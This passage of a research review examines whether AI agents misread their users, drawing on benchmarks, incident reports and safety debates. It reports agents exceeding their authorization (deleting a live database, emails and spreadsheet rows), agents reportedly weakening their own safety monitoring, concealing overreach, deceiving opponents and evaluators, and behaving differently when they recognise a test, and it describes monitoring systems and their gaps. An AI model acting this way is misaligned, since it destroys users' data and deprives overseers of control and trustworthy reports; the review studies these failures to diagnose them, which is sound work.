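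In another 91 pairs, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% in the harmful versions and 20.8% in the harmless ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. So agents were at most slightly more careful when overstepping would hurt someone.

TiGanEval and this benchmark penalise opposite errors. An agent that tries hard to anticipate its user's needs should do well on the payment task and badly with Emily's inbox, while an agent that does only what it is told should do the reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both studies, overstepped least often but ranked behind four other models at meeting unstated requirements on its first attempt. Results from one model can't establish a trade-off, and an agent that understood its users well would avoid it anyway, because it would recognise that the shop's owner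 wants a result and Emily wants advice.

### When the instruction fits several things

In server administration, a wrong guess about what the user means can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test version of the system deleted the company's live database along with backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on it.

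Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting outdated branches of a code project or restarting a service. For each one they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept everything else the same. The versions vary in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully specified action to a vague hint at one.
- **Target** has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects.
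- **Potential damage** has two levels. The wording places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo.

This makes 2,208 prompts. A program compares the system before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and excessive scope if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. The agents ran without asking for approval before each action. The table gives percentages of all runs.

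| | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Either or both | Correct and nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 19.8 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 36.8 |

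In the other runs, the agent asked a question, declined, or stopped without changing anything. When the agent did act, it overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The paper's abstract gives these figures as a share of all runs, which makes overstepping look about twice as common as it was for most of the agents. DeepSeek-V4 had the most errors and the most correct results because it acted far more often than the others.

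Uncertainty about the target hurt the agent's performance most. When the instruction named the target exactly and the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing 9.6% of the time. When the target was least certain, this error rate rose to 75.1%, and the share of correct actions fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

These errors differ from the ones in TiGanEval. If "the old one" fits several objects and nothing in the project singles one out, even an agent with perfect theory of mind could only guess. The agent's mistake is then acting on a guess when it could have asked, as the overconfident agent did with the old backups. The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, so they had some grasp of what they did not know. But even with the least certain targets, they acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs,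 depending on the configuration.

The results on potential damage are more puzzling. If a wrong deletion in the backup example costs *L* points and the other payoffs stay the same, the agent should delete without asking only if its probability *p* of being right satisfies

p > (9 + L) / (10 + L)

Raising the loss from 50 to 500 raises the threshold from 98.3% to 99.8%, so a greater potential loss should make an agent act less often and ask more. Yet the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction suggested little damage and 64.0% when it suggested a lot. The wording may have been too subtle. If the agents did notice it, they weighed the consequences poorly, and understanding more accurately what the user meant would not have fixed that.

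How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended heavily on the system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs in seven of the nine areas of work, but in 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that many actions in these two areas go through shared controls, so a change meant for one service affects others. An agent may know which service the user meant but fail to foresee what else its command will do, since that requires knowledge of servers rather than of people.

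These agents used small or older models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between kinds of uncertainty is more informative, because the same agents did the same tasks with every wording.

### Agents that deal with several people

All three benchmarks give the agent a single user. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to life in an organisation. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents and did their best to make them fail. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, long-term memory, control of their own virtual computers, and access to Discord, a group chat service. Each had an owner, the person who set it up, but other people and agents could also write to it.

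In several of the failures, an agent lost track of who knew something or who was allowed to know it. An agent called Ash posted on a public channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret. Another time, an agent refused to give somebody a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. Some agents also ran commands on their computers for people who had no connection with their owners, as long as the request was not obviously harmful.

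Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect, and what they owe to each. They say that without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Agents must therefore work out who is entitled to an answer, a difficulty that the false-belief task does not include.

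The researchers suggest that some of these failures could be read as deficits in theory of mind, and that weak theory of mind can make an agent's other faults more destructive. They use words like "believed" only for what the agents observably did and said, and make no claims about their internal representations. The study has no control tasks, and it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur because the researchers went looking for them.

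Ash might not have known that the channel was public, in which case it lacked a fact about its software. The agent that forwarded the thread might have checked the request for anything sensitive but not the thread itself. A language model also receives its owner's instructions, other people's messages and the contents of files as one stream of text, and it often has no reliable way to verify who wrote what. It could therefore make mistakes about who has authority even if it understood people well.

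### From the misreading to its cause

Capable agents often act on wrong estimates of what their users need, mean or permit, at least in these studies, which used situations designed to test for such errors. The results do not establish that the agents have a weak theory of mind.

Agents sometimes miss requirements that users have stated. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements and a few practice examples. They then tested the results on new cases, some of which depended on requirements that the examples did not illustrate. The best builders averaged 19.1 points out of 100 when they started from scratch and 31.6 when they extended an existing product. Agents built from scratch that scored 90 or more on the practice examples averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The builders had worked to the examples rather than to everything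 in the written requirements, but someone who saw only the disappointing product might easily conclude that they had misunderstood what the user wanted.

TiGanEval largely avoids this problem, because its models met most requirements once the instruction stated them. When an agent missed an unstated requirement, it may have failed to understand the user's purpose, to search the project for evidence, or to use evidence it had already found. The 21 runs in which an agent displayed a violation but did not fix it suggest the last of these. Ackerman similarly found that models could say what a teammate believed but did not use that information to choose a move. However, the evidence in TiGanEval was mostly about payments, files and measurements, so an agent that uses evidence badly would fail there whether or not it understood people.

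The agents' values could also explain the unauthorized actions in the study of authorization. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, but it could not say whether this was "benign" over-persistence or something worse. The same uncertainty applies to an agent that empties part of Emily's inbox. It may have taken "suggest" to include permission to delete. It may have understood the limit when it read the request but failed to apply it twenty steps later. Or it may have represented the limit correctly throughout but put a tidy inbox first, which would be knowing overreach. Zhang and colleagues would record the same unauthorized deletion in each case, because they scored the agents' actions without asking the agents beforehand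 what they thought the user had permitted.

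## How could a hidden deficit be detected and told apart from other failures?

An agent that deletes emails when its user asked only for suggestions may have a poor model of that user, but other faults could cause the same deletion. The agent may have a good model of the user but not use it when it acts. It may never have opened the message or file that would have made the user's request clear, or it may have lost track of the user's instructions during a long task. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it carries on when it is unsure. It may also know that the user would object and delete the emails anyway, which is knowing overreach.

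One failed run can't separate these explanations, but a tester can repeat the task with one change at a time:

1. Ask a copy of the agent what the user wants, and let the original act. The copy matters because such a question can change what a model does, as it did in the director task.
2. Give the agent a list of what the user believes and wants, as Ackerman did.
3. State every requirement and limit in the instruction.
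4. Replace the person with a thing. If the user has not heard that last night's backup failed, the tester could substitute a status page that still shows the backup as complete.

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| | Asked what the user wants | Beliefs and wishes listed | Complete instruction | Version without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of the user | Wrong answer | Large improvement | Success | Success |
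| Right model, left unused | Right answer | Little change, unless the list works as a reminder | Success | Success, if the agent neglects only what it knows about people |
| Evidence never looked at | Wrong or uncertain answer | Large improvement | Success | Failure |
| Instruction forgotten | Right answer early, wrong answer late | Improvement only if the list comes late | Failure in long tasks | Failure in long tasks |
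| Training that rewards completion | Right answer, or an admission of doubt | Little change | Success, unless a stated limit blocks the job | Failure |
| Knowing overreach | Right answer, unless the agent hides it | Little change | Failure when a stated limit blocks the job | No clear prediction |

A wrong model of the user and a failure to open a file produce clearly different results only in the last column, so a tester who leaves out the version without a person will confuse them. Forgetting needs a further check. The tester can keep the instruction the same, lengthen the work before the decision, and repeat the limit just before the decision in half of the runs.

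The last two explanations are the hardest to separate, partly because training that rewards completion may make an agent overstep knowingly. Concealment is a useful clue, because an agent that hides what it did probably expected somebody to object, which is evidence against a wrong model of the user. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The catalogue can't show how common such conduct is, since its compilers picked the most interesting cases from their own tests and took most of the rest from developers' reports.

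### A profile in place of one score

The first step in looking for a hidden deficit is to measure abilities separately instead of relying on an overall score. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that a raw benchmark score reveals little about which abilities a system has. It describes a method called ADeLe, which uses expert-written rubrics to rate how much each test item demands of each ability. A tester could rate coding tasks this way for both programming difficulty and how much the agent has to infer about its user. If the agent had a selective deficit, its success rate would fall steeply as tasks of equal programming difficulty required more inference about the user.

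*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar profile, which compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. It warns that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps, so a profile needs repeated runs.

A profile can still hide the weakness if its categories are too broad. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also divides intelligence into ten domains, but it places cognitive empathy under common sense, which is one part of general knowledge. A model that knows many facts could do well in that domain while understanding people poorly. The same paper describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to make up for a weakness. For example, a model might answer social questions correctly by recalling psychology papers, but fail when a user does something the papers don't cover.

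### Paired instructions and paired stories

TiGanEval, the benchmark in which an online shop's owner asks for a payment retry, gives each agent the same task with a partial and a complete instruction. Liu and colleagues also ran a third condition, in which they told the agent to treat the partial instruction as the whole specification and infer nothing beyond it. The three scores make it possible to calculate how much of the missing information an agent recovers by inference:

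Share recovered = (partial − literal) / (complete − literal)

The table applies this formula to five of the models. The first three columns give the percentage of requirements met on the first attempt.

| | Literal | Partial | Complete | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 36% |
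| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 27% |

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek met almost the same number of requirements with the partial instruction, but Kimi K3 gained much more from permission to infer. DeepSeek met half of the requirements even when told to infer nothing, either because its default coding practices happened to cover them or because it didn't follow the instruction to be literal.

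After the first attempt, the eight leading models met 37.0% to 58.7% of the requirements that the simulated user had just complained about, but at most 17.6% of the remaining ones that nobody had mentioned. Liu and colleagues then had three models write a plan before starting work. None completed more tasks on the first attempt, and the share of requirements that Kimi K3 met fell from 68.8% to 55.3%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the job, which fits the explanation that they never looked at the evidence.

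A tester should remove goals and limits from the instruction separately, because an agent may be good at guessing what result a user wants but poor at guessing which records it is allowed to open to get it. Removing both at once would combine the two abilities into one score. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well when the constraints were unclear, and that they seldom asked about them.

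Each false-belief story also needs a matching true-belief story, and a model should get credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always assumes the character is mistaken would then score zero instead of 50%.

The stories also have to be new. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a second generation of theory-of-mind tests whose makers wrote the questions from scratch to keep them out of training data. Its main example is ToMBench, which has 2,860 items in English and Chinese. According to the survey, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on ToMBench, but Gong and colleagues measured it at 79.7% on the same test, so the survey's claim is doubtful. Published questions can end up in training data, so a developer that wants to test later models has to keep some items private or write new ones each time.

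### Asking for an answer and an action

To test whether a model understands its user correctly but fails to act on that understanding, a tester needs to both question the model and observe what it does in the same scenario. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 390 scenarios written for this purpose. In one, a program stops because Python cannot find a package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it will not help.

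In one condition, models answered separate prompts about what the user believed, what sort of user this was, and how to help. In another, a single prompt told the model to work out the user's beliefs and background first and base its solution on them. The single prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score from 24.4 to 37.5 out of 100. A general request to reason step by step raised it only to 26.0, so most of the gain came from telling the model to consider the user. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only about five points each from the single prompt.

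GPT-5.6 Sol therefore didn't use everything it understood about the users. Its understanding was also incomplete, as it scored 45.6 when asked directly what they believed. Missing evidence mattered even more, since adding ten turns of earlier conversation to the prompt raised the score for solutions to 68.4. That conversation contained clues about the technical problem as well as the user, so the improvement may not have come from a better model of the person.

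Ruan and colleagues then gave models either the user's actual beliefs and background or those of a user from another scenario. The actual information generally improved the solutions, and the mismatched information lowered every model's average score, so models evidently use such information when they have it. But a description of what a user believes can also give away the answer, since a reader told that the user "believes" the package is missing will suspect that it isn't. A better control would add a similarly useful fact that isn't about anyone's mind, such as the name of the environment the program is running in.

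### Bets on what the user will do next

A prediction of what a user will do next can be checked against what the user does, whereas questions about what a user really wants often have no agreed answer. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest making agents place "bets" on one another's next actions and comparing the bets with what happens. In their example, a company's inventory agent might wrongly expect the pricing agent to cut prices. Repeated errors like this would point to weak theory of mind, provided each agent reasons well when tested alone.

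The same method works with users. Suppose an agent states a probability *p* that the user will approve its plan. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is

(p − o)²

where *o* is 1 if the user approves and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Consider again the two agents that had to interpret "delete the old backups", and suppose that 70% of the users who say this would approve a plan to delete them all. The cautious agent says 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The overconfident agent says 0.99, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29. Tests with complete instructions could not separate these agents, but about forty such forecasts would make the expected difference in their average scores twice its standard error.

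*ThoughtTrace* (2026) applied a version of this test to real conversations in which users had recorded their reasons and reactions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each user's next message, and another model rated how close each prediction was to the real message. All three did better when they could also see the user's recorded thoughts, so the thoughts contained something useful that the models had not worked out from the conversation. We would need human predictions on the same conversations to know whether a perceptive person would have worked it out.

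Bets only measure how well an agent predicts, and Riemer and colleagues found that a model can predict an opponent almost perfectly and still play badly. Users also don't object to mistakes they haven't noticed, so an agent can correctly predict that a user will approve even when it has misread the request. The agent should also bet on events that don't depend on anyone's choices, such as whether a program will pass its tests. If it is equally overconfident there, the overconfidence is a general problem, not one specific to predicting people.

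### Probes inside the model

A tester who has a model's weights could look directly for its estimate of the user. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers that could identify a character's beliefs from a small model's activations. A similar probe might show whether an agent represents deletion as permitted when it deletes something. If it does, the agent misjudged the permission. If it represents deletion as forbidden, the agent either failed to use what it had inferred or overrode it, and the probe can't distinguish between the two.

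This method is much less ready for use than the others. In 2025, Reid and colleagues described such techniques as promising but largely underdeveloped, and nobody has validated a probe for what users permit.

The agent's written reasoning is easier to obtain, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. An agent that writes "the user wants these gone" may have reached that view before it acted, or may just be producing a plausible explanation.

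### Reviewing agents at work

No set of tests covers everything users will ask for. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to a realistic but isolated trial, then a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. They suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of five, testers would expect an agent that misread 1% of simulated instructions to misread 5% of real ones. The factor is the tester's judgement of how far to trust the simulation. A pilot can also mislead, because close supervision may hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

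Users' reactions can reveal misreadings that the tester did not anticipate. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was worsening, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

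In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant deleting only the cells in certain columns or deleting entire rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. Sheahan notes that this error would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint. A mood search will miss any user who never discovers the loss. The assistant could not have known which reading was right, so its mistake was to act on a guess, as the agents that Ji and colleagues tested also did.

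OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents interpret instructions properly when they make destructive changes or handle sensitive data. The system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent may finish a deletion before the monitor reacts, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Some ways of connecting to OpenAI's models allow alerts but no automatic stop, and one is not monitored.

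OpenAI says that a flag means only that somebody should look at the agent's actions, not that the agent went against its instructions. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. An alert includes at most a category of concern, so a developer can't tell from it whether the agent misunderstood the user or knowingly overstepped. To find out, the developer has to recreate the flagged case in the lab and vary it, as in the table of explanations.

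### How unusual is the gap?

Suppose these tests show that a new model does worse on social tasks than on others. Most models may do somewhat worse on them, perhaps because the questions are harder, so the tester has to know whether this model's gap is unusual. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, explain the test that Crawford and Howell introduced to the field in 1998:

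t = (x* − x̄) / (s √((n + 1) / n))

Here *x\** is the single case's score, and *x̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* controls. The square root accounts for uncertainty in the controls' mean. The result follows a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than a normal distribution to account for uncertainty in *s*.

To apply the test to models, take each model's social score minus its task score. Suppose that 20 reference models score on average 5 points lower on the social tests, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the new model scores 20 points lower. Then

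t = (−20 − (−5)) / (5 √(21/20)) ≈ −2.93

with 19 degrees of freedom. If the new model were an ordinary member of the reference group, a gap this large would occur about 0.4% of the time. Treating the 20 models' mean and standard deviation as exact would give 0.13%, which overstates the evidence.

Subtracting the scores makes sense only if both tests use equivalent scales. If they don't, the tester has to standardise the scores first. The usual test for standardised scores gives too many false alarms when the case is more than two standard deviations from the controls on both tests. At eight standard deviations, it finds a discrepancy where none exists nearly 35% of the time, instead of 5%. This matters for AI because a new model can be far better than its predecessors at everything. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend a Bayesian version of the test, which controls these errors better.

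Neuropsychologists also require an abnormal score, not just a large gap between scores. In *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016) note that researchers used to claim a dissociation whenever someone scored abnormally on one test and normally on another. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, scores of −2.01 and −1.99 would count as a dissociation. Their stricter rule requires both an abnormal score on the first test and an abnormally large difference between the two. Under this rule, none of the ten people they tested with lifelong trouble recognising faces showed a clear dissociation between faces and objects. Those who were worse with faces also tended to be worse with degraded drawings of objects.

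The strict rule may be too demanding for AI systems. Suppose the reference models average 80 on tasks and 75 on social tests, and a new model scores 95 and 75. The new model fails the first condition because its social score is ordinary. Yet the gap between its scores is 20 points, compared with 5 for the reference models, and its skill will lead developers to trust it with bigger jobs, as in the hazard argument. A tester should report both results and say which concern each one addresses.

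The test also misses many real deficits. With 16 controls, it detects a model whose true score is two standard deviations below average only 58% of the time, and adding more controls raises that to at most about 64%. Running the new model many times makes its own score more precise but does not reduce the natural spread among the reference models, which makes moderate deficits hard to detect. Testing many abilities raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent scores and a 5% false alarm rate on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag a model with no deficit.

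### How a false alarm can arise

The calculation also assumes that the social and task tests are equally good at revealing differences. Imagine that every model has just one general ability, *a*, and that its percentage score on a test of difficulty *d* is

100 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose the task test is easy (*d* = −3) and the social test is hard (*d* = 0). A strong model with *a* = 2.9 scores 99.7 on the task test and 94.8 on the social test, a gap of 5 points. A weaker model with *a* = 1.3 scores 98.7 and 78.6, a gap of 20. These are the gaps in the worked example, yet neither model has a selective deficit. The weaker model is worse at both tests, but the task test is so easy that the two models' scores on it differ by only 1 point.

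A test's discriminating power is its capacity to spread people's scores out. One common measure multiplies the variance of the scores by their reliability, the share of the variance that isn't random error. In *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, anxiety affected verbal and spatial memory differently. The researchers then checked that the two memory tests had similar difficulty and discriminating power, because a mismatch could have produced the same result. Few studies of language models make this check. A tester can also compare the new model only with reference models of similar general ability, or use a version of the single-case test that adjusts for general ability.

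A ceiling effect, in which most scores are near the maximum, can cause a false alarm on a single test. If 20 reference models average 99% on false-belief stories with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a model that scores 95% has a *t* of −3.9, although it missed only four more questions in a hundred than the average. Scores this close to the maximum are also far from normally distributed, so the calculated probability is unreliable. Tests made for people have ceiling effects too. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions* defines a ceiling effect as an average score of at least 80% of the maximum. On four picture-based tests of theory of mind, it found ceiling effects in 86.7% to 94.7% of cases for healthy participants, compared with 36.8% to 50.0% for clinical groups.

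The reference models may also be related to one another. Developers often build new models from older ones or train them on other models' output, so 20 models may not be 20 independent cases. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture. Developers had trained six of them from scratch and adapted the other 15 from those six. If the 20 models in the worked example came from four families whose members behaved almost identically, the tester would in effect have four controls. With the same mean and standard deviation, *t* would be −2.68 with 3 degrees of freedom, and the probability would rise from 0.4% to 3.7%.

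Models from the same family also tend to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a link between how differently two models seem to generate text and how often they fail on the same questions. If most of the reference models come from one family, a model from another developer may look abnormal merely because it differs from them. The tester should therefore use one model from each family, or at least check whether the result holds when a whole family is left out.

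### Simulated users, disputed meanings and recognised tests

Most of these methods need a user who behaves the same way for every agent, so most researchers simulate one with a language model. To check theirs, Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, and 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the user could have noticed. That makes the simulated user consistent, but real users lose patience, change their minds and mention things nobody asked about.

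A more serious danger is that a simulated user talks the way language models expect people to talk, so an agent with a wrong idea of how people phrase their wishes could do well in the simulation and badly with real people. The risk is greatest when the simulated user and the agent are related models. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user in TiGanEval and was also one of the models tested, though it did not do unusually well. In BASIS, Qwen3.8-27B scored the answers, including its own. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores in 83% to 87% of the sampled cases, so a difference of a few points between two models may come from the scorer. A few dozen sessions with real people would be a useful check on either benchmark.

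People also disagree about what an instruction meant. Liu and colleagues judged that 56% of the first instructions they sampled from SWE-chat were incomplete. Ruan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, found that about 47% of the instructions in their own sample were incomplete or incorrect. The two studies defined the problem differently, which is enough to account for the nine-point difference.

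When careful readers disagree about an instruction, the tester can compare the agent's confidence in each reading with the share of people who chose it, rather than score the agent against a single correct answer. For example, before the agent starts, the tester can ask ten people what "delete the old backups" means. If seven say all of them and three say only the superseded ones, the best estimate of the probability that the user means all of them is 0.7. An agent that is almost certain of either reading has misjudged the instruction, even if it picks the one this user had in mind. Disagreement among people also limits how often any agent can be expected to agree with them.

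Models may also recognise that they are taking a test, as GPT-5 seems to have done when it cited published research on false beliefs. An agent that knowingly oversteps could then hide this by behaving well during the test. Trying to behave well wouldn't hide an inability to infer what the user wants, but recognising the test might, because it could prompt the model to look for a mistaken belief that it would have overlooked in an ordinary request.

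Testers can make a test harder to recognise by building its tasks from real sessions and placing the crucial ambiguity within routine work. They can then compare how often the system misreads requests in the test with how often it misreads similar requests in monitored use. A much higher rate in monitored use would suggest that the test was still too easy to recognise, though it could also mean that real users are harder to understand than those in the test.

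## Would better modelling of people make AI systems safer?

A developer who finds that an agent misreads its users will probably try to teach it to understand people better. But knowing what users believe and want also makes it easier to mislead them, so some researchers would prefer systems that know less about people.

### The case for better models of people

Street argues that inferring goals could help with alignment directly and could also correct a weakness of current training. Developers train models on ratings from thousands of people, which pushes them towards what users like in general. A model that can infer what a particular user wants can adapt to that user during the conversation. It can also adjust its explanations, including those of its own actions, to what the user already knows.

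Street extends the argument to norms. People judge an action partly by what the person who did it knew and intended, so an assistant that can't infer intentions will give poor moral advice. If a user is hurt because a friend left them off a guest list, good advice depends on whether the friend did it on purpose. An assistant also has to recognise harmful intentions to know when to refuse. Most people who ask which knot is hardest to untie have an innocent reason, but a few intend harm.

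*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) treats matching beliefs as part of alignment itself. Two people can agree politely while talking about different things, and training a model to give replies that people prefer doesn't directly teach it to notice when this happens.

Modelling people well would take a lot of information. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held design sessions with 26 people who build AI products. They concluded that a system with theory of mind would have to account for the social setting, changes from moment to moment and differences between individuals. They did not test whether such products would serve users better. They also cite earlier studies in which people objected to home devices that watch and listen continuously. An assistant may therefore be unable to learn what its users think without monitoring them more closely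 than they would like. Street adds that mental states soon change, so a system that adjusts to them correctly may soon be wrong again.

### The case for knowing less about people

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue that safety researchers should work more on systems without human models, their term for what a system learns about people's preferences, approval or thinking. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge results, such as approving something after a quick look. A system learns from those judgements, which are only a proxy for what people want.

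Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that modelling people can make an AI system's work harder to audit. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and planners check the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about planners, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what planners approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

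Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that half of the system's designs are good, and that the planners approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

If the system's knowledge of the planners raises the approval rate for bad designs to 60%, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.61. The system produces as many good designs as before, but the planners' approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

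In a second argument, about programming errors, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that pursues the opposite of its goal because of a mistaken plus or minus sign. The result is probably harmless if the goal was to solve puzzles, but could be terrible if it was to satisfy human preferences. They also think that a small design change could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them. The model would help the system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and what they will overlook.

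Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are hard to avoid. A transport network, for example, is for people, and any explicit specification of it will leave out things they care about. A system that people supervise closely is also likely to learn about its supervisors, so avoiding human models altogether could mean giving up a good deal of human supervision.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Developers of language models have done the opposite, so it is too late for these systems to avoid human models entirely. Kumar and Garrabrant also remark that human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all. A language model with weak theory of mind falls between the two, because it has learned a great deal about people in general but may still misjudge the person it is working for.

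*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists harms that better theory of mind could make worse. Models can already infer a writer's age, gender and education from anonymised text, and might come to infer beliefs and preferences from ordinary conversation. Models have, when under pressure, deceived users, and they have misled evaluators about their abilities, so a misaligned model might also lie about its theory of mind during a test. Users might become too attached to systems that seem to understand them. Groups of agents could exploit one another, escalate conflicts or secretly collude.

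Most of the studies in the survey show that models can do something harmful, but not that theory of mind enabled them to do it. In simulated war games, for example, many models escalated unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear strikes. Nguyen fears that better theory of mind would make agents more effective in such conflicts. But an agent with weak theory of mind could also start a conflict by mistaking an opponent's defensive move for an attack.

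### Deception and persuasion in experiments

In Ackerman's game, a player loses half a point for lying to an opponent, and the lie can only help if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, so a good liar has to know what the opponent believes. Models lied more with thinking than without it, and they were also much better at lying only when the opponent would otherwise answer correctly.

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may explain this. The newer models may also have expected the opponent not to believe them. A lie that loses a team half a point and denies the opponents a full one is worthwhile only if the opponent is more likely than not to believe it, and players have little reason to trust a tip from the other team. The score for strategic deception counts passing in this situation as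 a failure, although it may be the better move. Because the game allows lying, the results don't show that these models would deceive their users.

Slater and colleagues tested a related skill, getting characters to hold particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. Both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. The researchers call this a positive sign for alignment because it suggests models would be better at informing people than at deceiving them.

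The gap is less reassuring given its likely cause. Giving someone a true belief requires making sure they see what happens, and giving them a false one also requires controlling what they don't see. A more capable model may overcome this extra difficulty, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the best model in the study. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to produce, so the study measures what models can do and provides little evidence about what they would do without such instructions.

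Weak theory of mind doesn't prevent persuasion either. In the MindGames experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 persuaded human targets about as well as people did, although it rarely asked the targets what they wanted. A developer who deliberately kept a model poor at reading people would lose the benefits of better modelling without reliably preventing persuasion.

### Can reading people be separated from exploiting them?

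A player in Ackerman's game has to estimate what other players believe, whether to help them or to deceive them. The player needs to work out that a teammate is wrong to know when to help, and that an opponent is right to know when to lie.

When models with thinking turned off were given a list of everyone's beliefs, they became almost perfect at judging when to tell a teammate something, but their score for strategic deception rose only from 14.8% to 28.6%. They may have failed to see that lying could help them, or their training may have discouraged it. The study had few models for this comparison, and the 95% confidence interval around the 28.6% runs from about 1% to 56%, so the difference between helping and lying could be much smaller or larger than it looks.

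A developer might try to remove the dangerous part of the skill. Nguyen suggests research into three methods that could reduce the risks while keeping the useful parts: training a model to forget certain knowledge, adjusting its internal signals, and training it against disturbances to those signals. There is no evidence yet that these methods can separate the two. They may not be able to, because Sahin and colleagues found that models use many of the same attention heads for false beliefs and copied Python lists. Damaging those heads to prevent deception could make a model worse at programming and at noticing that its user is mistaken.

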